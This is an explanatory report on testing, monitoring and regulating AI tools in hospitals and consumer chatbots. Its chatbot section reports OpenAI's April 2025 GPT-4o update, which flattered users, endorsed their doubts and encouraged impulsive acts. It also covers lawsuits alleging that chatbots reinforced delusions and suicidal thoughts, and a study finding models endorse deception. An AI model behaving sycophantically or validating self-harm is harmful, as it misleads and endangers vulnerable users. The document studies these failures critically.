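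The tool had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it was labelling every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected that the patients had changed, since the new infants were younger and more of the blockages were on the right side. It gave the tool each child's age and whether the affected kidney was the left or right, but this raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Preparing the new images in the same way as the originals did not help until the team also saved them as JPEGs, which raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the tool on both sets of data, and its AUC was 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial with 202 new patients.

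This is close to a textbook series of PDSA cycles. The team tested a plausible explanation, found it wrong and moved on to another. The faulty tool ran for months, but no child had an unnecessary test because of the fault.

Silent trials also weaken the usual reason for keeping a test small, since they can include every patient without exposing any of them to the tool's mistakes. They resemble the case in the worked example where a regulator can learn about a technology without allowing its use. The main drawback is that patients wait longer for a tool that may turn out to be good. Silent trials can also be easier to approve. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that ran its software silently, which let local managers approve the work as a service evaluation.

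Hospitals often use silent trials poorly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians found in the patient. No formal guidelines exist for these trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, says she wants silent trials to become mandatory.

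Even a good silent trial cannot show how doctors will respond to an alert, because they never receive one. The trial also has to run before hospitals come to depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's tool silently side by side, but the four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not turn them off for a study.

### Local checks, drift and the power to stop

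A hospital that buys a tool instead of building one can still validate it on its own patients, but many do not. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. They found that published advice on governing these tools mostly assumes the staff and budget of a large academic hospital.

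Checking an AI tool once, at installation, is not enough, because patients and treatments change. Engineers use the term "drift" for the resulting change in performance, which can occur even if nobody has altered the tool. For example, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 9 to 21 percent between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

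That count shows something had changed, but not how many of the extra alerts were false, since COVID-19 can make patients dangerously ill. Someone has to look into the cause and have the authority to act. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic was causing false alerts.

Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, propose hospital oversight boards that decide in advance who is accountable, what evidence a tool needs before wider use, and which results should lead staff to stop it or restore an earlier version. Duke University's health system already has a similar arrangement, in which tools must pass a series of checkpoints. Hussein and colleagues report that it covered 52 models when Duke's staff described it.

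These practices fit an older idea, the learning health system, in which clinicians change their practice based on what the records of ordinary care show, and the changed practice produces new records. *The HALO Model* (Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to AI. A team defines a problem, designs, builds and assesses a tool, pilots it, and monitors it in use, then starts the next round with what it learned from monitoring. Zai and colleagues acknowledge that many health systems lack the means to do this kind of monitoring.

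Their model and the one from Saini and colleagues are both proposals without results from patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that papers often call for clear ownership and rules for retiring a tool, but found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire tools in practice. The literature on hospital AI, like PDSA reports, therefore documents the method much better than its use.

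### Changes approved in advance

Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, explains that rules for medical devices have typically covered "locked" software, which always gives the same output for the same input. AI tools need frequent updates. If regulators required a separate application for each update, they would discourage makers from fixing known faults, but letting makers change a tool freely would undermine the original approval.

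Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). When a company applies to sell a device, it can describe the changes it expects to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess their effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The version of the guidance issued in August 2025 keeps this approach (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

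If a company sold the Toronto kidney tool as a medical device, its plan might include the entries below. The figures are invented, except for the Toronto team's goal of finding 90 percent of obstructed kidneys.

| Planned change | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the tool for a new make of ultrasound machine | 300 scans from that machine, 100 of them showing an obstructed kidney, with none used in training | The tool finds at least 90 percent of the obstructed kidneys, and does no worse than before on other machines |
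| Adjust the alert threshold for one hospital | A three-month silent trial at that hospital | The tool finds at least 90 percent of the obstructed kidneys and clears at least half of the others |

If a retrained version found only 85 percent, the company would have to keep the old one. It would need a new application to use the tool on adults, because the plan covers only infants.

The plan depends on realistic tests. A company that tested each update on stored JPEG images would have easily met the first requirement and still sold a tool that failed on PNGs. The 300 scans need to arrive in the form a working clinic would supply.

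Like PDSA, the plan requires people to commit themselves before they see the data. The commitment is enforced far more strictly, since an outside body reads the plan and a failed test blocks the change. The London hospital teams had no such pressure and seldom wrote down a prediction. However, a PDSA team makes predictions to learn from being wrong, and may respond with a change that nobody had thought of, whereas a company with an approved plan can make only the changes it foresaw. Such a plan might not have included the Toronto team's eventual repair, a change of file format.

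The plan governs changes the maker makes to the tool, but the pandemic altered sepsis alerts without any action by Epic. Many hospital tools never go through the FDA. MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that the agency had just authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis, although hospitals had long used sepsis tools that it had not reviewed. Two years earlier, the FDA had clarified that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a medical device. Britain is testing other ways to regulate medical AI in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox discussed later.

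### Effects on patients

An accurate prediction helps only if someone acts on it and the action does some good. Researchers rarely check whether this happens. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis which found that researchers had evaluated three of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA by early December 2025 for clinical effectiveness. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths in their 2026 study, so it cannot show whether Epic's improved tool saves lives.

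One of the more encouraging results comes from a different sepsis model at two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compared almost two years before the hospitals introduced the model's alerts with about five months afterwards. The in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5 points), a relative fall of 17 percent.

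Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to call a doctor, which they did for about 55 percent of them. Those patients were more likely to get antibiotics on time, which could plausibly have reduced deaths. But the researchers also suggest that the alerts may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, in which case a less accurate tool might have worked almost as well. Five months is also a short period, and comparing one hospital group with its own past cannot rule out other causes.

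Randomisation deals with that last problem. In 2021, shortly after the critical Michigan study, researchers at MetroHealth published a randomised trial of the first version of Epic's model in their emergency department, where doctors and pharmacists received the alerts. Patients got antibiotics sooner with the alerts. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed the study in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Both results can be right, because Michigan tested predictions across a whole hospital and MetroHealth tested one way of responding to them in one department. A hospital might have rejected a useful alert if it considered only the AUC, or installed it on wards where it mostly wasted nurses' time if it considered only the MetroHealth trial.

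### Why the cycle can work here, and where it fails

Clinical AI has advantages for iterative testing that most other uses of AI lack. A hospital has records of which patients a tool scored and what happened to them. Sepsis usually appears within hours or days of a warning, so the hospital can see the results before its next decision about the tool. It can also limit the tool to one department and, if it has given someone the authority, switch it off to protect later patients.

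Rare events are still hard to detect. Kwong and colleagues checked whether the kidney tool worked equally well for different groups and found that it caught every obstructed kidney among girls, but the second silent trial included only six. A tool that catches three out of four obstructed kidneys would catch all six about 18 percent of the time. Hospitals could pool their data, but each trains its own copy of Epic's second version, so evidence from one hospital does not fully apply to another.

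Another weak point is that responsibility may be spread among clinicians, hospitals, vendors and developers, as Saini and colleagues observe. They also doubt that a doctor's ability to override a recommendation is enough of a safeguard. In the Epic case, the company could test its tool by its own definition, and hospitals could assume the company had done the testing. Neither had to show that the alerts improved care before their use spread. Anyone could have stopped using the tool, but that did not make anyone responsible for deciding whether to.

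The hardest problem is that a tool changes the habits of the people whose work produces the data. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes two such changes that a silent trial does not reveal: alarm fatigue, in which staff faced with too many alerts start to ignore them, and automation bias, in which they follow the software even when their own judgement would have been right.

Changed habits also distort later measurements. Wong and colleagues used the standard definition of sepsis, which requires evidence that doctors suspected an infection, and they took orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures as that evidence. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, it helps the patient meet the definition, and the tool looks more accurate than it is. An alert can also lead to treatment so prompt that the patient's organs never begin to fail. The patient then doesn't meet the definition,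 and the alert counts as a false alarm even though it helped. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out.

A hospital that retrains its tool on such records builds these errors into the next version. It can avoid this by continuing to withhold some alerts at random to maintain a permanent comparison group. Withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once staff believe they save lives, so the best time to arrange this is before the tool goes live.

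## Chatbot updates reversed in days and harms found much later

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can try a new version on a small share of users, watch how they react, and return everyone to the old version within about a day. Few hospital wards can test a change so easily. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a bad ChatGPT update four days after starting its release. Yet when families blamed chatbots for the deaths of their children, companies took months or years to restrict the kind of use the families complained about. Companies had much the same technical means to correct both problems, but harm to vulnerable users is rarer, slower to develop and much harder to measure than an irritating change of tone.

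### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT several times a year. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and the model is trained to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT had used since May 2024. The update combined several intended improvements involving user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery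 and agreement) in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, generally gave good results. So did an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand worried about its tone and style and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

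The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

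The steps of a PDSA cycle are easy to find in this account.

| Step | What OpenAI did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Combined several changes that had each looked good alone | It chose no measure of flattery, though staff knew of the risk |
| Do | Ran offline tests, hands-on testing and a small user trial | The trial recorded what users liked and how much they used the model |
| Study | Weighed the users' ratings against the testers' remarks | It trusted the ratings |
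| Act | Released the update to everyone within two days | It went from a small trial to full scale with no stage between |

The Plan step failed first because nobody was measuring the fault, so no trial result could count against the update for it. The Study step might still have caught the problem, because the testers had noticed something. Reed and Card describe both errors in hospital projects.

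Another, less obvious flaw in the trial was that OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on that test even if its answers were poor. As with Epic's first sepsis tool, a larger trial would not have exposed the problem.

After the release, OpenAI ran what amounted to a second cycle and did it well. It watched for two days, recognised the fault and reversed the change. It could do so because the old version was still available and ordinary users could easily see the flattery. But the test was not small, since it involved hundreds of millions of people, and a rollback cannot undo what someone did over that weekend with the model's encouragement.

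OpenAI then revised its release rules. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and publish known limitations even for minor updates. The commitment to block launches is the most useful change, because it would have altered the decision in April. The alpha phase may help less, because people who volunteer to test software are unlikely to resemble the users most at risk, and they will notice an odd tone sooner than a growing dependence.

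### Deaths, lawsuits and restrictions

Some people use chatbots for company or confide in them when they are in distress. Character.AI, which two former Google employees founded in 2021, offers conversations with artificial characters, many based on celebrities or fictional figures. More than 20 million people use it each month, according to a court notice from American states described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). ChatGPT is a general assistant, but OpenAI admitted after the April update that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

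Public reports of a death linked to a chatbot go back at least to March 2023, when a Belgian widow blamed her husband's suicide on his six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app. American lawsuits followed the next year. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a reprinted CNN story, covers the cases against Character.AI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers the more recent ones against OpenAI.

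| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida, dies by suicide | Fact; the chatbot's role is in dispute |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI | Allegation |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, dies by suicide | Fact; the chatbot's role is in dispute |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI | Allegation |
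| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Company's action |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to back-and-forth chats for users under 18 | Company's action |
| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle five cases, including Garcia's | Agreement, with no finding of fault |
| January 2026 | A San Francisco judge groups the Californian cases against OpenAI | Procedural ruling |
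| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | Fact; several causes |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Allegation |

In none of these events did a court find that a chatbot caused a death. The grouped lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The states' complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe without good grounds. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing.

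In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the family was improperly suing in two courts at once, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge rejected that argument but did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame. The California proceeding began with 13 lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and had 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This increase does not settle whether ChatGPT caused the harm, and publicity about the early cases may have prompted some of the later ones.

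Character.AI's finances would have threatened the business even without the legal liabilities and regulators it cited, so its bankruptcy also shouldn't be read as a verdict on its safety. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, from the chief executive's court declaration, that the company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The bankruptcy is still relevant to whether those in charge will correct a product. State attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with outstanding safety and privacy problems, presumably because a buyer that pays for a large and devoted audience may be reluctant to restrict it.

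### Four days and three years

The table below shows the time from the start of exposure to the first action that ended it or gave someone a way to limit it.

| Exposure | Start | Correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery from the April update | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began on 28 April 2025 | 4 days |
| Open-ended chats between minors and Character.AI's characters | About autumn 2022, when the platform opened | Restriction announced in October 2025 | About 3 years |
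| Teenagers' conversations with GPT-4o | May 2024 | Parental controls in September 2025 | 16 months |

Character.AI restricted young users 20 months after Setzer's death and about a year after the first lawsuit over it. In the meantime, it had made smaller changes, such as adding pop-up messages that direct users to mental health services. OpenAI introduced parental controls five months after Raine's death and about a month after the first lawsuit over it. Nobody can say whether an earlier restriction would have prevented either death, and parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents turn them on.

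Raine's case also shows that a rollback is only reassuring if the earlier version was safe. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so his parents' complaint is about earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI restored an earlier version on 28 April, which removed the fault that users had noticed but returned them to a model that some families consider dangerous for other reasons. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the grouped cases arise from GPT-4o in general.

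The harm can also be hard to recognise in the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek philosophers' word for a good life, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Habib believes these conversations persuaded his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The court has not yet examined this interpretation. If he is right, a filter for talk of self-harm could have missed much of the danger.

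### Studies of prolonged use

Controlled studies can show how common such harm is, at least for milder effects that occur often enough to count. Lawsuits can't, because they start with people who were harmed. The most informative study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which altered an open-weight model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

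People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no clear effect on that inclination among people who had only one conversation.

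Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. Twenty-three percent of participants showed it. The researchers estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The pattern is an early sign of dependence rather than a diagnosis, and the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. But people who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

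A two-week trial would have produced more favorable results. If the warm versions lost their appeal at a steady rate, they would still have led by nearly 8 points after ten sessions, and a company could easily have mistaken that for a lasting preference. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than the politics group did, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A two-week trial would have caught less of that growth. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. A shorter trial might have picked up some of that if it had asked people how they felt about stopping.

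Kirk and colleagues tested how a chatbot behaves. The amount of use also matters, but the evidence for that is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of topic. The voice modes were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, but these advantages disappeared among people who used them for longer each day.

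Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The regression coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose their own amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the chatbot's average effect. It also provides little evidence about very heavy use, since the average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user spent 28 minutes.

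The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who had chosen a companion chatbot for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users, and continued intensive use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the association. Early use predicted lower well-being only through continued use, and this indirect effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. A study that ended after a few weeks could not have detected this pattern.

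Zhang and colleagues cannot establish which caused which, because they measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who is becoming unhappy may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not complete the second survey, and those doing worst may have been among them.

Prolonged chatbot use is not necessarily harmful. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which university students used Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, on about three and a half days a week. The users' resilience increased while the comparison group's stayed level, and the users' sense of belonging also seemed to improve. Whether prolonged use is harmful evidently depends on the chatbot's design and the measure of success its makers choose.

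### Why ratings can rise while harm grows

Users often prefer answers that are worse for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports that participants nonetheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

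Ratings from ordinary use show something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over personal judgements and decisions to the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-up than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers are unsure why. Some users later regretted messages that Claude had written for them, but any ratings they gave came before the regret.

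Ratings can miss dependence partly because a thumbs-up records how someone feels at the end of an answer, while dependence takes weeks to develop. People who quit a product, or are too unwell to use it, also stop rating it. Usage figures are even more misleading, because a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot uses it more, and the company counts that as success. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 relied on both ratings and usage data.

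Severe harm to a few users also barely changes an average. Suppose an update goes to a million users and raises the share who are satisfied from 80 to 82 percent, while the number who suffer serious harm rises from 10 to 30. Even if all 30 were satisfied before and gave a thumbs-down afterwards, they would lower the satisfaction rate by only 0.003 percentage points. The gain among other users is more than 600 times as large. To detect the increase in serious harm, a company has to count those cases separately.

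### How many users a trial would need

OpenAI defends its approach by arguing that tests before a launch cannot predict every problem. It says it tests extensively for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but that "real-world use helps us spot problems" that are subtle or new. For rare harms, the arithmetic partly supports this.

If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, the probability that a trial with *n* users includes no one who is seriously harmed is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 300,000.

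| Users in the trial | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 460,000 | 99% |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues was large for a psychological experiment, but it would have had less than a 4 percent chance of including at least one such case. These figures hold only if the company hears about every case. If it hears about one in ten, it needs 3 million users for a 95 percent chance of learning of at least one.

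To establish that a chatbot caused suicides or breakdowns among its users, a company would need a comparison group, because these harms also happen among people who never use a chatbot. Suppose that one person in 100,000 suffers the harm anyway and the chatbot doubles the rate. The standard formula for the size of each group is 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₂ − *r*₁)², where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rates, here 0.00001 and 0.00002, and 7.85 reflects the usual requirements of 5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Each group would need about 2.4 million people.

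Short trials are even less likely to detect a rare harm. If the risk is one in 100,000 over a year, spread evenly, a two-week trial covers a twenty-sixth of that time, so it needs 7.8 million users for the same 95 percent chance of seeing a case. If the harm occurs only after months of use, a two-week trial will miss it however many people take part.

OpenAI is therefore right that no ordinary trial would reveal such rare events. But this does not excuse the April update, because its flattery was common enough that many users noticed it within a weekend and some testers sensed it beforehand. The difficulty of detecting rare events also does not justify releasing a product to everyone at once. For a company with 500 million users, a trial with 300,000 people involves 0.06 percent of them. At the assumed rate, the company should expect three cases in the trial and 5,000 if it releases the product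 to everyone. Smaller companies would have to include a larger share of their users. For a company with 20 million users, the same trial would involve 1.5 percent of them, and two comparison groups of 2.4 million each would involve almost a quarter.

Wide use also reveals a harm only if someone counts cases and has a comparison group. OpenAI could keep a randomly chosen 1 percent of its users on the previous version for a year, much as a hospital might withhold some sepsis alerts. Those 5 million people would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate. The company would still have to find out what happened to people away from the chatbot, perhaps by matching accounts with health or death records, and many users would reasonably object.

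A more practical option is to count warning signs that are more common than the harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. A sign that appears in one conversation in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of turning up in a random sample of about 3,000, and automated tools can search for it without staff reading what people wrote. But nobody knows how often such a conversation precedes a crisis. Sharma and colleagues could measure mainly the potential for harm, because they seldom saw what users did next. A company that used these signs to stop a release would have to set the threshold largely by judgement, before seeing the satisfaction figures.

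## Regulatory sandboxes and government trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority agrees on the terms of a trial with the company, follows the results and can end the trial. The chatbot companies, by contrast, designed their own trials and judged the results. The authority may also want to learn how well its own rule works, since a rule written for doctors or for older software may block a useful product or miss a dangerous one. The idea started in British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), and several governments now apply it to AI.

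### From application to exit report

To seek an exemption in Utah, a company starts by describing its product, its likely users and the rule that stands in its way. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office then checks which exemption the company wants. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and a working group of the state medical board review the plan, and most applicants have to revise it several times. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the company also supplies a demonstration version for officials to attack. The office and the agency that regulates the profession then sign an agreement that fixes the limits, the safeguards and the data the company must report each month.

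When a company leaves a regulatory sandbox, Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires the authority to write an exit report on what the company did, what resulted and what both sides learned. The company can use this report as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

Sandboxes differ in what they may relax. Utah can suspend a state rule for one company or let the company satisfy it in another way, but it cannot waive federal law, privacy law or a patient's right to sue. The AI Act protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, though they remain liable for damage to others. Britain's medical sandbox mainly examines how existing rules apply to new products, and it does not allow those products to be used in decisions about patients.

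### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in April 2024 and selected five technologies for a one-year pilot. For the second phase, it chose seven from 51 applications (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). Applications closed in July 2025, the agency and the companies wrote test plans that autumn, and testing ran for about five months. Only three of the seven products went through these tests; experts discussed the other four in workshops.

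One of the three, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The company tested two safeguards, first in a controlled setting and then in a "shadow run" under real conditions, much like a silent trial. A filter that removes invented content worked in both. A guardrail against users who try to manipulate the software greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the controlled setting but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. The controlled test was therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. The report also states that about 39 percent of real-world notes contained out-of-scope output without guardrails and 20 percent with them. It does not reconcile this with the shadow-run result, though the two findings may refer to different combinations of safeguards.

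The workshops highlighted a risk of adding features one at a time. Numan, a weight-loss company, presented a wellness product that combined clinician-reviewed test results, a memory of past conversations and advice tailored to a patient's condition. Each feature seemed low-risk, but participants thought the combination looked like a medical device. OpenAI's flattering update similarly combined changes that each looked good alone. Participants also expected clinicians to check a reliable tool's output less carefully over time, which would weaken a safeguard that many companies rely on.

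The programme has not changed any rules so far. The MHRA made 31 recommendations, including a legal basis for the pre-approved change plans that American regulators already accept, and passed its findings to a national commission on medical AI. The report is not formal guidance. An independent evaluation found that participants liked the programme but complained most consistently that it had not yet led to clearer rules. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

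### The EU's national sandboxes

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, the category with the heaviest duties under the Act. These trials run for a limited time set out in a plan and mainly test whether a system complies with the Act. Marcelin reports that the Spanish authority used the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. The guidelines are useful to other companies but did not change any rule.

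Only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for setting them up, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The new deadline is 2 August 2027. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox.

The timetable gives regulators little time to learn from the sandboxes. Under the original schedule, the sandboxes and the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on the same day, so regulators could not have used the sandboxes to prepare for the duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those duties. A country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will therefore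 have four months to learn from it before the duties apply, which is less time than the Airlock spent on testing alone.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's legislature created its AI office in 2024. The office first signed agreements with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps dentists diagnose certain conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It has since approved five more health pilots. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for a total of up to three years.

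The most controversial pilot involves Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026. The software asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. A doctor approves every renewal in advance in the first phase, reviews every renewal soon afterwards in the second, and checks only a random sample in the third.

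Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Agreement rises to 97 percent under a lenient standard that counts approval by either of two doctors. Doctors considered 31 percent of the software's referrals to them too cautious. Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements on a small sample, and the state has started an independent review.

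Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 191 drugs on its list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later tightened the rule to 250 for each group of medicines. This is much better, but an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals still has a 78 percent chance of not appearing among 250. The office also removed two drugs from the list. After about three months, it reported no serious safety incidents in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits because most measurements of benefits come in later phases.

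In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because a doctor was still checking every renewal. That was a fair reason during the first phase, but it is unclear how officials will respond to a similar request once doctors no longer check every renewal. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

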